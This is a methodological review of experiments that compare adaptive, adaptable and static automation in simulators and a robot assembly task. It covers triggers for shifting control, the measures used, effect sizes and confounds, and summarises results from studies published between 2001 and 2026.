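# Methodological limits of experiments on adaptive and adaptable automation

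## What do experiments on adaptive and adaptable automation compare?

Adaptive and adaptable automation both let the division of work between a person and a machine change during a task. The system decides when control shifts in adaptive automation, while the person decides in adaptable automation. In static automation, the division stays fixed. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, compare these arrangements mostly in simulators, with cockpits, military vehicles and industrial plants in mind.

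The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed divisions of labour between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better, and designers used such lists to assign every function once, before a system went into service. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) recount in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that by the 1980s several researchers were proposing that the assignment should change with the demands of the moment. By then, static automation was known to cause several problems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, name over-reliance, fading skills and reduced awareness of the situation. They also cite what Earl Wiener called "clumsy" automation, which adds work just when the operator has least time for it. For example, a pilot may have to reprogram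 the flight computer in the last minutes of descent because air traffic control has changed the runway.

### One plant under three control modes

aCAMS, a program that simulates the air supply of a spacecraft cabin, illustrates the difference. It came out of European Space Agency work on how operators perform under stress in a closed cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*. An operator monitors four quantities. In the version that *Pattern Recognition of Momentary Mental Workload Based on Multi-Channel Electrophysiological Data* describes, oxygen must stay between 19.6% and 20.0%, pressure between 990 and 1,025 millibars, carbon dioxide between 0.2% and 0.6%, and temperature between 19.5 and 22.0°C. A computer normally regulates all four, but when the automatic controller for one of them fails, the operator has to regulate that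 quantity by hand.

Suppose the operator must also answer messages and log readings. Under static automation, the designer might assign oxygen and pressure to the computer and the rest to the operator, and that split would stay the same however many messages arrived. Under adaptable automation, the operator has a switch for each quantity, gives the computer control of temperature when messages pile up, and takes it back later. Under adaptive automation, one rule determines when the computer takes control of temperature, and another determines when it returns control to the operator. Experimenters call these conditions control modes.

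Sources disagree about where static automation ends and adaptable automation begins. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, class an ordinary autopilot as static even though the pilot can switch it on and off. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) defines automation as adaptable if a person can activate it or change its level while the system is running, which would include the same autopilot. Under this definition, an experiment's static condition has to prevent the operator from switching the automation on or off, or it is an adaptable condition. Some designs also mix adaptive and adaptable automation. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that early adaptive systems either ask permission before taking over or announce that they will do so unless the operator objects. When the system asks permission,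 the person still decides, so the automation is adaptable even though the system prompts the decision.

A shift can also be large or small. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the cabin, a computer might only display the oxygen reading, or it might diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more of the task and acts at later stages. Two experiments with the same control mode can therefore differ greatly in how much work the machine takes over.

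### What sets off a shift

An adaptive system needs a trigger, the rule that sets off each shift. Parasuraman and colleagues sort triggers into five kinds.

Critical events are the simplest trigger for adaptive automation. For example, the computer might take control when cabin pressure suddenly falls. Designers can write such rules in advance, but only for events they foresee, and the rules don't account for how well the operator is coping.

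With a performance trigger, the system scores the operator's work and steps in when the score drops below a threshold. Many experimenters take the score from a small secondary task added for the purpose. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, object that adding an artificial task to real work is unfeasible, which leaves only scores from the main task. Such scores are also slow, with a delay that Parasuraman and colleagues put at tens of seconds to many minutes.

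Physiological triggers rely on signals from the brain, heart or eyes. Hancock and colleagues explain that a classifier is trained on recordings of the same operator, or of similar ones, to distinguish high from low workload, and then estimates the operator's state continuously during the task. These triggers can also shift work to the operator. The design in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019) lowers the level of automation when an air traffic controller's vigilance drops, so that the controller has more to do. De Greef and Arciszewski point to two weaknesses of bodily signals: they lag behind the workload that causes them, and they can indicate strain in someone who is performing well through extra effort.

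Operator models use the structure of the task to predict when a person is likely to be overloaded, and schedule the shifts accordingly. The shifts therefore come at the same moments for every operator. Parasuraman and colleagues even describe this kind of automation as static. Hybrid triggers combine two or more of the other kinds. For example, a rise in heart rate might trigger a shift only if errors also rise.

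Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, offer a wider scheme that adds time, the location of the automated system (such as an aircraft's position) and the phase of the mission as triggers. They also count the operator's own request as a trigger, which they describe as the original one, and so classify adaptable automation as a kind of adaptive automation. Under any scheme, an "adaptive" condition in an experiment always uses one particular trigger with one particular threshold. A poor result may therefore reflect a badly chosen trigger or threshold, and may not show how a better choice would have performed.

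### The usual laboratory tasks

Much of the research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which NASA introduced in 1992 as a set of tasks similar to the work of an aircraft crew. Its designers wanted experimenters to have "freedom to use nonpilot test subjects" (*The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*). The participant does four tasks at once: press a button when a light comes on, retune radios on spoken instruction, use a joystick to hold a drifting circle in the centre of a grid, and keep two fuel tanks near 2,000 units by controlling eight pumps, some of which fail.

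*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the battery that can run both adaptive and adaptable automation. Each of the four tasks has an on/off switch for its automation, which makes the battery adaptable. The experimenter can instead program forced handovers, in which the computer takes over a task when the participant's score falls below a threshold, and the participant cannot take it back until performance has stabilised. The experimenter also sets how well the automation performs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

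Simulated process control, with the cabin as the standard case, is slower. The operator diagnoses faults and controls quantities that drift, and experimenters can adjust the load by changing how many quantities the operator must regulate by hand.

Military researchers prefer tasks in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles. In the simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues used, one person identified targets from a drone's camera, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive condition, an automatic target recogniser took over identifying targets if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. The experiment compared this condition with manual work and static automation, but it had no adaptable condition. This omission is common in the literature. Evidence that adaptive automation beats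 static automation cannot show that it also beats adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when to automate a task.

In a driving simulator, the participant sits at a steering wheel in front of a projected road. Control switches between automated and manual driving, either because the driver chooses or because the system reaches a limit and returns control to the driver.

### What experimenters measure

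Christopher Wickens, writing in Hancock and colleagues, links four outcomes to the degree of automation: performance when everything works, performance when the automation fails, workload, and situation awareness. Experimenters often measure trust as well.

Experiments measure routine performance directly from the task, as reaction time, targets correctly identified, or minutes during which the oxygen was out of range. The standard measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the classic task battery, the simulation pauses while the participant fills it in. The Army version instead asks for a single rating from 1 to 10 at regular intervals. This avoids the pause but loses the detail of the separate ratings, and Vogl and colleagues call it "an admittedly imperfect solution".

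Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Experimenters can measure it by asking the operator questions. In the unmanned-vehicle simulation, operators received yes-or-no questions among the radio messages, some about what was on the map and some about what it implied.

Performance after a failure needs to be measured separately from routine performance because the two can move in opposite directions. The National Academies cite the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation helps when everything works but makes people more dependent on it when something fails. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a battlefield simulation in which a decision aid gave correct advice 80% or 60% of the time. Participants' accuracy fell sharply when the advice was wrong, and it fell further with the more reliable aid because errors were rarer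 and people had stopped looking for them. To study this, experimenters stage a fault and record how long the operator takes to notice it and recover. The first failure is the most informative because the system has worked until then.

Trust is the attitude that the automation will help a person reach a goal in uncertain circumstances. Experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, operators may distrust a controller but leave it running because they lack time.

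These outcomes may not improve together. A control mode could lower the operator's workload but also leave them less aware of what the plant is doing. Whether that counts as a success depends on how often the plant fails.

### Two designs and one unit of comparison

In a between-group design, each participant works under only one control mode, so nothing carries over from one mode to another. But people differ a great deal in skill and in how they use rating scales, which makes differences between the modes harder to detect. Random assignment evens out the groups on average, though in a small experiment one group can easily end up with more quick learners.

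In a within-person design, every participant works under every mode. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between people, so fewer participants can give the same precision. However, experience accumulates across sessions. Someone who has spent an hour under adaptive control enters the adaptable session with more practice, more fatigue and perhaps new habits. Researchers vary the order of the modes to spread these influences evenly, but each participant can experience a first automation failure under only one mode, whatever the order.

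To compare results across tasks and scales, researchers convert them into effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviation units. Suppose that operators rate their workload at 55 on average under adaptive control and at 47 under adaptable control, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 16. Then

d = (55 − 47) / 16 = 0.5.

If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of the adaptive group would report a workload above the adaptable group's average, so the two groups would overlap heavily. A related measure, g, corrects d for a slight upward bias in small samples. With 12 people in each group, a d of 0.50 corresponds to a g of 0.48.

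Within-person experiments often report d_z, the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If people who give high ratings under one mode also tend to give high ratings under the other, with a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The same gap of 8 points then gives a d_z of 0.79, even though the operators felt no more relief. Comparing a d_z with a d without converting one to the other therefore makes the effects in within-person experiments look larger than they are.

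### The argument at stake

The argument for adaptive control is that deciding when to hand over a task is itself a task, and it arises when the operator has the least attention to spare. In their review of aviation, Vogl and colleagues warn that this decision can intrude on "already overtaxed pilots". De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the switch altogether, in which case adaptable automation would fail in the emergencies that justify having it.

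Defenders of adaptable control answer that a system that shifts control by its own rule creates a different kind of work, because the operator has to notice the shift, work out why it happened and keep track of who is doing what. Charles Billings and David Woods raised this worry in 1994, and Parasuraman and colleagues agree that unpredictable shifts could impair situation awareness and even raise the workload they were meant to reduce. They note that several simulation studies suggest otherwise, but that it is unclear whether those results would hold in practice. They also expect some skilled operators to resent having a computer control when they may use their skill. According to the National Academies, the advantage of adaptable control is that a person who orders a shift knows it is coming and can prepare for it.

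Parasuraman and colleagues describe the choice between adaptive and adaptable automation as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. An experiment could in principle measure how much effort it takes a busy operator to decide when to change the automation, how often the operator forgets to do so, how often an automatic trigger fires at the wrong moment, and how much an unexpected change disrupts the work. These quantities may well differ between a plant that is running normally and one in trouble. In 2013 Hancock and colleagues listed the relative merits of system-based and user-based adaptation among the field's unresolved issues, and in 2022 the National Academies were still asking for research on the benefits and drawbacks of each.

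What an experiment can settle depends on its validity, which methodologists divide into four kinds. Statistical validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support a claim that two control modes do or do not differ. Internal validity concerns whether the control mode caused the difference, since one group may also have had more help from the automation or more practice. Construct validity concerns whether the conditions and measures represent what they are meant to, such as whether one trigger with one threshold can represent adaptive automation as a whole. External validity concerns how far a result applies outside the laboratory, such as whether a finding from students minding a simulated cabin for an afternoon also holds for licensed operators on a night shift in a real control room.

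## What have the direct comparisons found?

Few experiments have compared adaptive automation directly with adaptable automation. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) reports that in 2022 Gloria Calhoun, who has studied drone operators for the US Air Force, found about ten publications on adaptive automation for every one on adaptable automation. The main direct comparisons come from eight projects published between 2001 and 2026. In most of them, adaptive control did better on some outcomes and adaptable control did better on others. The triggers for changing the automation range from brain signals to a car's position on the road, and the results depend partly on the choice of trigger.

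### Triggers based on performance

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes two experiments for NASA in which students did three tasks at a fictional plant. They kept the water in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units, reset any of four gauges that rose above 75, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges.

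In the first experiment, 17 students who had passed a preliminary test worked through 30 monitoring periods, each shorter than ten minutes, in six sessions. With adaptable control, the student pressed a key to hand the gauges to the computer and pressed it again to take them back. Montgomery compared this with four adaptive modes. In some, the computer took over the gauges only when a reservoir left its safe range, while in others it also reacted to errors on the gauges and slow clicks on the bars. Some modes returned the gauges automatically once performance recovered, and the others left the student to take them back.

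The control mode made no difference to how well the students managed the reservoirs, but they did better on the gauges with adaptive control. Students with adaptable control correctly reset 86% of the gauges that needed it, compared with 95% in the adaptive mode where the computer watched all three tasks and the student decided when to take the gauges back. Students also clicked on the bars faster in that adaptive mode, in 1.38 seconds on average against 1.50. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences as large. Montgomery attributes them to heavier use of automation. With adaptable control, the computer ran the gauges for an average of 19 screen updates per period, compared with 30 in the modes that switched automatically in both directions and 53 when students had to take the gauges back themselves.

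Adaptable control did better on a different measure, how often students pressed a gauge key while the computer was running the gauges. Such a press suggests that the student had lost track of who was in charge. Students did this on 1.4% of the updates the computer handled under adaptable control, 6.1% when the computer took the gauges and the student took them back, and 9.4% when the computer switched control in both directions.

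Average total scores were nearly equal for adaptable control and the adaptive mode with the best gauge results, at 1,872 and 1,869 points, when Montgomery credited students with an estimate of the gauges that the computer reset. The original scoring gave students nothing for those resets and had seemed to favour adaptable control too, by 1,714 points to 1,367.

The second experiment, with 18 students, added a mode in which the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch, but the student still had to press the key. This is adaptable automation with a prompt, although Montgomery calls it a hybrid. Students reset 86% of the gauges without prompts, 90% with them, and 95% when the computer took over automatically. Students again pressed the fewest gauge keys by mistake when unprompted, although this difference was significant only when the reservoirs were hard to control.

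This experiment also compared two versions of the performance trigger. One fired as soon as performance crossed a threshold, and the other fired only after performance had stayed beyond it for two consecutive updates. When students worked under time pressure, emergency shutdowns of the plant increased with task difficulty if the trigger was immediate, but hardly increased if it was delayed.

A 2012 experiment in a version of the simulated spacecraft cabin assigned 36 people to adaptable control, adaptive control triggered by events, or adaptive control triggered by the operator's performance. They trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise intended to cause stress.

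None of the three modes had a clear advantage in performance. People with adaptable control managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence than people in either adaptive group. People who worked with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than both other groups. The group with the event trigger showed no such strain, so an experiment that tested only the performance trigger would have made adaptive automation in general look like a strain on operators.

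*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a comparison that Kidwell and colleagues presented in 2012. Each participant supervised several simulated drones under both adaptive and adaptable control. The automation applied to one task, analyzing images from the drones. Adaptive control raised the degree of automation when the operator's performance dropped, while adaptable control let operators change it at any time in an on-screen window.

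When participants controlled the automation themselves, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating work keeps operators involved and alert to unexpected events, but takes time they could spend on the task. This explanation fits both results, though the experiment did not measure how long operators spent delegating.

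### Triggers based on workload

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports the most favourable results for adaptive automation. Participants monitored instruments, managed resources and tracked a moving target, much as in NASA's task battery. Only the tracking task shifted between manual and automatic control. Electrical brain signals determined the shifts in one experiment, and participants made them by hand in another, so the comparison between adaptive and adaptable control spans two experiments.

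People who controlled the automation themselves reported a higher workload and managed resources less well than those with the adaptive system, who knew better what the gauges showed. The first experiment also divided people by "complacency potential", a measure of how inclined someone is to rely on automation without checking it. The adaptive system improved knowledge of the gauges among people who scored high, who are also the most likely to stop looking at instruments. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a trigger based on brain signals may improve awareness at the level of perception while reducing mental workload.

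Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used a computer model of workload instead of bodily signals, which they consider too noisy for practical use at present. They assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of demands in the US Army's version of the task battery, so that the program could estimate a pilot's workload at any moment from what was happening on the screen. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program selected the task whose automation was expected to reduce workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the program selected a task to return to the pilot.

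The experiment compared two ways of making these shifts. With forced handoff, the program made the shift and the pilot could not reverse it. With voluntary handoff, the switch for the selected task turned red or green as a suggestion, and the pilot decided whether to follow it. Vogl and colleagues treat both as adaptive automation, but under the field's common definitions only forced handoff is adaptive, and voluntary handoff is adaptable automation with prompts.

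Twenty-four qualified Army pilots, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, completed four ten-minute blocks. They used voluntary handoff in two blocks and forced handoff in the other two, once each with a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits, and once each without it. Averaged across the blocks with and without the panel, the pilots scored 69% on the radio task with voluntary handoff and 44% with forced handoff. Their scores on the other three tasks did not differ significantly, and neither did their workload, which they rated on average at 61 on the NASA-TLX with voluntary handoff and 62 with forced handoff.

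The program froze at intervals, and pilots answered questions that measured their situation awareness. On questions about what the situation meant, they scored 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. On questions about what was on the screen, such as which lights were on, they scored 0.56 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. Both differences were significant. One of the questions about meaning was "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?" Pilots who set the switches themselves have an obvious advantage on that question, so the gap may reflect their memory for their own actions more than their understanding of the flight.

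Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoff increases trust, based largely on where the pilots looked. While the fuel task was under automatic control, pilots spent about 13% of their viewing time on it with voluntary handoff and 26% with forced handoff. The researchers interpret less looking as more trust, but complacent people also look less. Ratings on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

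The report's recommendation to hide the panel during operations is harder to reconcile with its data. The report says the panel made multitasking less efficient and weakened the pilots' ability to anticipate events. But in its table of averages, multitasking efficiency is about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and the anticipation scores are 0.63 and 0.29. For the handoff findings, the averages for the radio task and for comprehension do match the text.

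### Triggers based on place and distance

Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, studied a simpler kind of shift, in which drivers in a simulator always steered for themselves but the steering sensitivity could change. Turning the front wheels by one degree took 25 degrees at the steering wheel on the low setting and 12.5 degrees on the high setting. Low sensitivity makes it easier to hold a straight line, while high sensitivity avoids large steering movements in bends.

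Twenty-four drivers, aged 22 to 30, drove the same 14.3-kilometre road under four conditions. The car travelled at a constant 100 km/h, so each drive took just under nine minutes. The road began with slower traffic to overtake, continued as an empty straight and ended in a series of curves. In two conditions the steering stayed on one setting. In the adaptive condition it changed at fixed places, such as 100 metres before the first curve. In the adaptable condition the driver changed it with buttons behind the steering wheel, and an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same places.

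In the curves, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car changed the setting than when they changed it themselves. The differences met a strict threshold for significance, which for 24 drivers corresponds to a d_z of at least 0.55. Melman and colleagues attribute them to some drivers in the adaptable condition spending part of the curves on the wrong setting, and to all of them having to think about when to press the button. Effort did not differ between the two modes during overtaking, where the car changed the setting while drivers were still weaving through traffic. NASA-TLX ratings for the whole drive did not differ significantly either. Adaptive control therefore helped only in the curves, where the right setting mattered most and the car changed it before the difficulty began.

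*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* used a physical robot instead of a simulator. Its title is a reply to Calhoun's 2022 article "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation". In a session of about an hour, participants assembled a simplified gearbox once by hand and then four times with a robotic arm, which held the gears, placed them in the housing and inserted the screws. The analysis covers 27 people: 10 with static automation, 6 with adaptive and 11 with adaptable automation.

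Each mode controlled the arm's speed differently. In the static group, the arm always moved at 65% of its maximum speed of half a metre per second. In the adaptive group, a camera measured the distance between the arm and the person's head and hands five times a second. The arm moved at full speed when this distance was more than 75 centimetres, slowed as the distance shrank and stopped at 25 centimetres. In the adaptable group, participants used three buttons to set the speed to 30%, 65% or 100% of the maximum.

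The robot's part of the work took an average of 320 seconds per gearbox in the adaptive group, 381 seconds in the adaptable group and 446 seconds in the static group. Time was the only measure of work or experience on which the adaptive and adaptable groups differed significantly. The estimated effect was large (g = 1.07), but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.14, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. Because the experiment manipulated the robot's speed, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* warns against interpreting the times as a pure measure of performance.

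The adaptive and adaptable groups each differed from the static group on some ratings, but not from each other. People in the adaptive group reported more "flow", the experience of being absorbed in an activity, than people in the static group, and felt that the workplace suited them better. People in the adaptable group reported more autonomy than the static group, but also higher task demands. Satisfaction with the collaboration, perceived safety and the robot's perceived intelligence did not differ significantly among the three groups.

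### A mode that combines the two

Designers can let both the system and the operator change the level of automation. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, compared such a hybrid with fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation on a simulated robotic arm, as part of research on operating equipment in space remotely. In the hybrid, the system selected the level by default, but operators could override its choice when they wanted to and had time.

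In routine scenarios, the hybrid mode improved performance and reduced workload. Operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive modes. Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation in the hybrid mode, so they do not take them as proof that sharing the decision works better. An operator who leaves most of the work to the machine will naturally report a low workload as long as everything goes well.

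In their review of earlier research, Melman and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. They say operators reported a higher workload with adaptive than with adaptable control, and liked adaptive control less because they found its triggers confusing or inappropriate. When operators controlled the automation themselves, they often selected the highest level, which left them with little to do.

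### The comparisons side by side

Dashes in the table stand for missing figures.

| Experiment | Participants per condition | Time on task | Trigger of the adaptive mode | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, experiment 1 | 17 students, within-person | Six sessions of five periods, each under 10 minutes | Performance | Adaptive: more gauges reset. Adaptable: fewer mistaken key presses. Reservoirs: no difference |
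| Montgomery, experiment 2 | 18 students, within-person | 20 periods in four sessions | Performance, immediate or after a delay | Adaptive: more gauges reset. Adaptable: fewer mistaken key presses when the task was hard |
| Bailey and colleagues | – | – | Brain signals | Adaptive: lower workload, better knowledge of gauges |
| Swiss cabin experiment | 36 in three groups | 3 hours of training, 4 hours of testing | Events or performance | Performance: no clear difference. Adaptable: more confidence. Performance trigger: more strain |
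| Kidwell and colleagues | –, within-person | – | Performance | Adaptive: slightly faster image analysis. Adaptable: slightly better change detection |
| Li and colleagues | – | – | – | Hybrid: better routine performance and lower workload, mainly through more automation |
| Melman and colleagues | 24 drivers, within-person | Four drives of about 9 minutes | Position on the road | Adaptive: better lane-keeping and less effort in curves. Preferences divided |
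| *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* | 10 static, 6 adaptive, 11 adaptable | About 1 hour, five gearboxes | Distance from the robot | Adaptive: shorter robot cycles. Ratings: no significant difference between adaptive and adaptable |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 pilots, within-person | Four blocks of 10 minutes | Model of workload | Adaptable: better radio work and comprehension. Adaptive: better perception. Workload: no difference |

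### Where the results agree and conflict

In routine performance, adaptive control helps mainly with the function that the system adjusts. Students reset more gauges if the computer decided when to take them over. Drone operators analysed images faster when the system set the level of automation for that task, and drivers steered better through curves when the car adjusted the steering. The benefits rarely spread to other work. In the fictional plant, students did not control the reservoirs any better even though the computer had taken over the gauges, and the drone operators were slightly worse at detecting changes.

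Two results do not fit this pattern. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, participants managed resources better with adaptive control, as its advocates predict, even though the automation affected only the tracking task. But the Army pilots did much worse on the radio task when shifts were forced, even though the program could take over that task. Both experiments used similar sets of flight tasks and a trigger meant to track workload, so the type of task alone cannot explain the conflicting results. The experiments differed in how they estimated workload, whether the adaptable mode came with suggestions, and how many tasks the computer could take over.

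The results conflict most on workload. Compared with adaptable control, adaptive automation reduced workload when brain signals triggered the changes and when the changes came at fixed places on the road, at least in the curves. Using a workload model as the trigger made no measurable difference to Army pilots. A performance trigger increased workload in the simulated cabin, and adaptive control apparently also increased it on the robotic arm. The Swiss experiment shows most directly that the trigger matters, because all three groups had the same program, training and noise, and only one of the two adaptive groups reported extra strain. Melman and colleagues pass on the possible explanation that the performance trigger was not sensitive enough and so rarely changed anything. Participants would then have had no timely help from the system and no way to call for it.

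*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, which reports the gearbox experiment, also suggests that the extra demands of setting the robot's speed under adaptable control may matter only while the arrangement is new. Ratings of task demands in the adaptable group fell from 3.1 after the first gearbox built with the robot to 1.7 after the fourth. But they fell by almost the same amount in the adaptive group, from 2.7 to 1.3. Both groups were learning to build gearboxes, which would explain the decline just as well.

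The findings on situation awareness are more consistent when its components are examined separately. People keep better track of which tasks are automated when they shift control themselves. The students' mistaken key presses and the pilots' answers about recent automation both point to this, in experiments that used different tasks and were published 25 years apart. The likely reason is that someone who has just pressed a switch already knows that control has shifted.

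Adaptive control may instead help operators know what the displays show. Bailey and colleagues found this benefit for gauges, and the Army pilots were better at reporting what was on the screen when the system forced the shifts in control. The drone experiment is a partial exception, since operators detected changes slightly better with adaptable control. There may therefore be a trade-off between knowing the state of the automation and knowing the state of everything else, which a general claim that either mode "improves situation awareness" would obscure.

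People do not always prefer the mode in which they perform better. Drivers performed better in the curves when the car changed the steering sensitivity, yet 13 of the 24 preferred to change it themselves and 11 preferred to leave it to the car. When they ranked all four conditions, adaptive control divided them more than adaptable control did. Twelve drivers ranked adaptive control first, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Nine ranked adaptable control first and four ranked it third or fourth. Melman and colleagues suggest that fewer people dislike adaptable control because a driver who likes one setting can keep it. Drivers who ranked the fixed low setting highly did use low sensitivity more often when they had the choice.

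Confidence was also higher with adaptable control in the simulated cabin. The evidence that adaptable control increases trust is weaker. Trust in the gearbox robot rose over the session but ended at similar levels in all three groups, and the Army pilots' questionnaire ratings of trust did not depend on the kind of handoff. Neither experiment therefore supports the common expectation that people will report more trust in a system they can overrule.

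People also used their control differently across the experiments. Students in the fictional plant used little automation, partly because they earned points only for gauges they reset themselves. Operators of the robotic arm apparently chose the highest level of automation much of the time. Drivers changed the steering sensitivity 5.5 times per drive on average, while the automatic system changed it three times. About ten of the 24 drivers switched to high sensitivity for the curves before the arrow advised it, but about five were slow to switch back after overtaking, and one drove all the curves on the low setting. People working with the gearbox robot changed its speed only about once on average, and most soon set it to the maximum and left it there.

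Personality may account for some of this variation. In the drone experiment, highly extraverted participants chose a level of automation at which the computer acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose one at which it needed their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong. Two people in the same adaptable condition could therefore work with quite different amounts of automation, and either amount could differ from what an adaptive system would have given them. If workload or performance then differs between the adaptive and adaptable modes, the difference may come from how much the computer did as well as from who decided when it acted.

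## Do the experiments compare the two kinds of control fairly?

An experiment on whether the person or the system should decide when control shifts would ideally change only who decides. The direct comparisons all change more than that. People under adaptive control usually also get a different amount of automation, at different moments, with different information on the screen. These extra differences are confounds because, if the results differ, researchers cannot tell whether they or the control mode was responsible. Careful design can remove some confounds, but one is unavoidable because people who control the automation have to spend effort on controlling it.

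### The quality of the trigger

A trigger can fail to shift control when the operator is overloaded (a miss) or shift it when the operator is coping (a false alarm). Both errors can occur while the automation itself works perfectly.

Suppose a program checks an operator 1,000 times during a session, and the operator is overloaded at 100 of those checks. A trigger that catches 80% of the overloads and reacts wrongly to 20% of the normal moments would produce 80 useful shifts, 20 misses and 180 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its shifts would be unnecessary. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses.

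Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested how well performance triggers can work by comparing algorithms for deciding when the automation should step in. They used data from three experiments, in which 10, 38 and 40 people operated a simulated industrial process. The algorithms differed in which task supplied the score (the main task or a secondary one), the baseline for judging that score (such as a moving average of performance), and how far performance had to deviate from the standard before the trigger fired.

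None of the algorithms worked convincingly, though they were generally better at preventing misses than false alarms. Scores from the main task also worked better than scores from secondary tasks, which surprised the researchers. The usual argument for a secondary task, which Montgomery also gives, is that busy people work harder to protect their main task, so the strain affects other tasks first. Sauer and colleagues conclude that an effective performance trigger may be hard to design for highly complex work.

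After this result, advocates of adaptive control can still blame the trigger for a poor outcome, such as the extra strain in the noisy simulated cabin, but they cannot assume that a better trigger is available, at least for complex work. Algorithms of this kind were weaker at avoiding false alarms, so unnecessary shifts could have caused the strain in the cabin. That complicates the explanation that Melman and colleagues pass on, which is that the trigger fired too rarely.

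Sensor errors also affect when adaptive automation is triggered. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) had a computer take over the steering in a driving simulator when the driver looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. The eye tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes, and the program counted those gaps as looking away.

The steering experiment by Melman and colleagues favored the adaptive mode instead. The car changed the setting at fixed places, so the adaptive mode never had to detect anything, which the researchers list as a limitation. Their finding that adaptive control helped in the curves therefore applies to a car with an accurate map and well-chosen switching points, and a car that had to infer the driver's state might do worse.

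### The amount and timing of automation

The students in Montgomery's experiment earned points only for gauges they reset by hand, so they had good reason to use little automation when they controlled it themselves. According to the instructions, they could score more by controlling the gauges manually, provided they avoided emergency shutdowns and caught most of the critical readings. Their use of automation did not rise significantly when the main task became harder. The experiment therefore compared adaptive control with a form of adaptable control in which students had an incentive not to use the automation.

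One of the four adaptive modes is a closer match to adaptable control. It reacted only to the reservoirs and returned the gauges automatically, and the time the computer spent running the gauges did not differ significantly from that under adaptable control. Montgomery's averages imply that students reset about 81% of the gauges in this mode, compared with 86% under adaptable control. Only the two modes that monitored all three tasks and ran the gauges automatically for longer did significantly better than adaptable control. This supports Montgomery's explanation that the advantage came from heavier use of automation.

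Timing is harder to isolate, as *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) illustrates. The experiment used the simulation with a drone and a ground vehicle. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions, four each with manual control, static automation and adaptive automation. In the static condition, the automatic target recogniser came on halfway through the mission and stayed on. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four map changes so far.

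In the second half of the missions, people noticed 57.8% of the changes with adaptive automation and 42.9% with static automation. They also rated their workload lower with adaptive automation, at 24 out of 100 compared with 33. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the improvement in noticing changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The averages differ by 15 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of 35%.

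The timing of the help was almost identical in the adaptive and static conditions. The recogniser came on at the same point in both, except in four of the 64 adaptive missions, when the person had done well enough to receive no help. The results were the same when the researchers left out the people who received no help. They still attribute the benefit to helping people when they need it, and *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* cites the experiment as evidence that adaptive automation improves performance.

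Better-timed help therefore cannot explain the 15-point difference. People may have tried harder if they realised that the help depended on their performance, or the difference may be partly chance. To test the effect of timing, an experiment would need a third condition in which the same help arrived at moments unrelated to performance.

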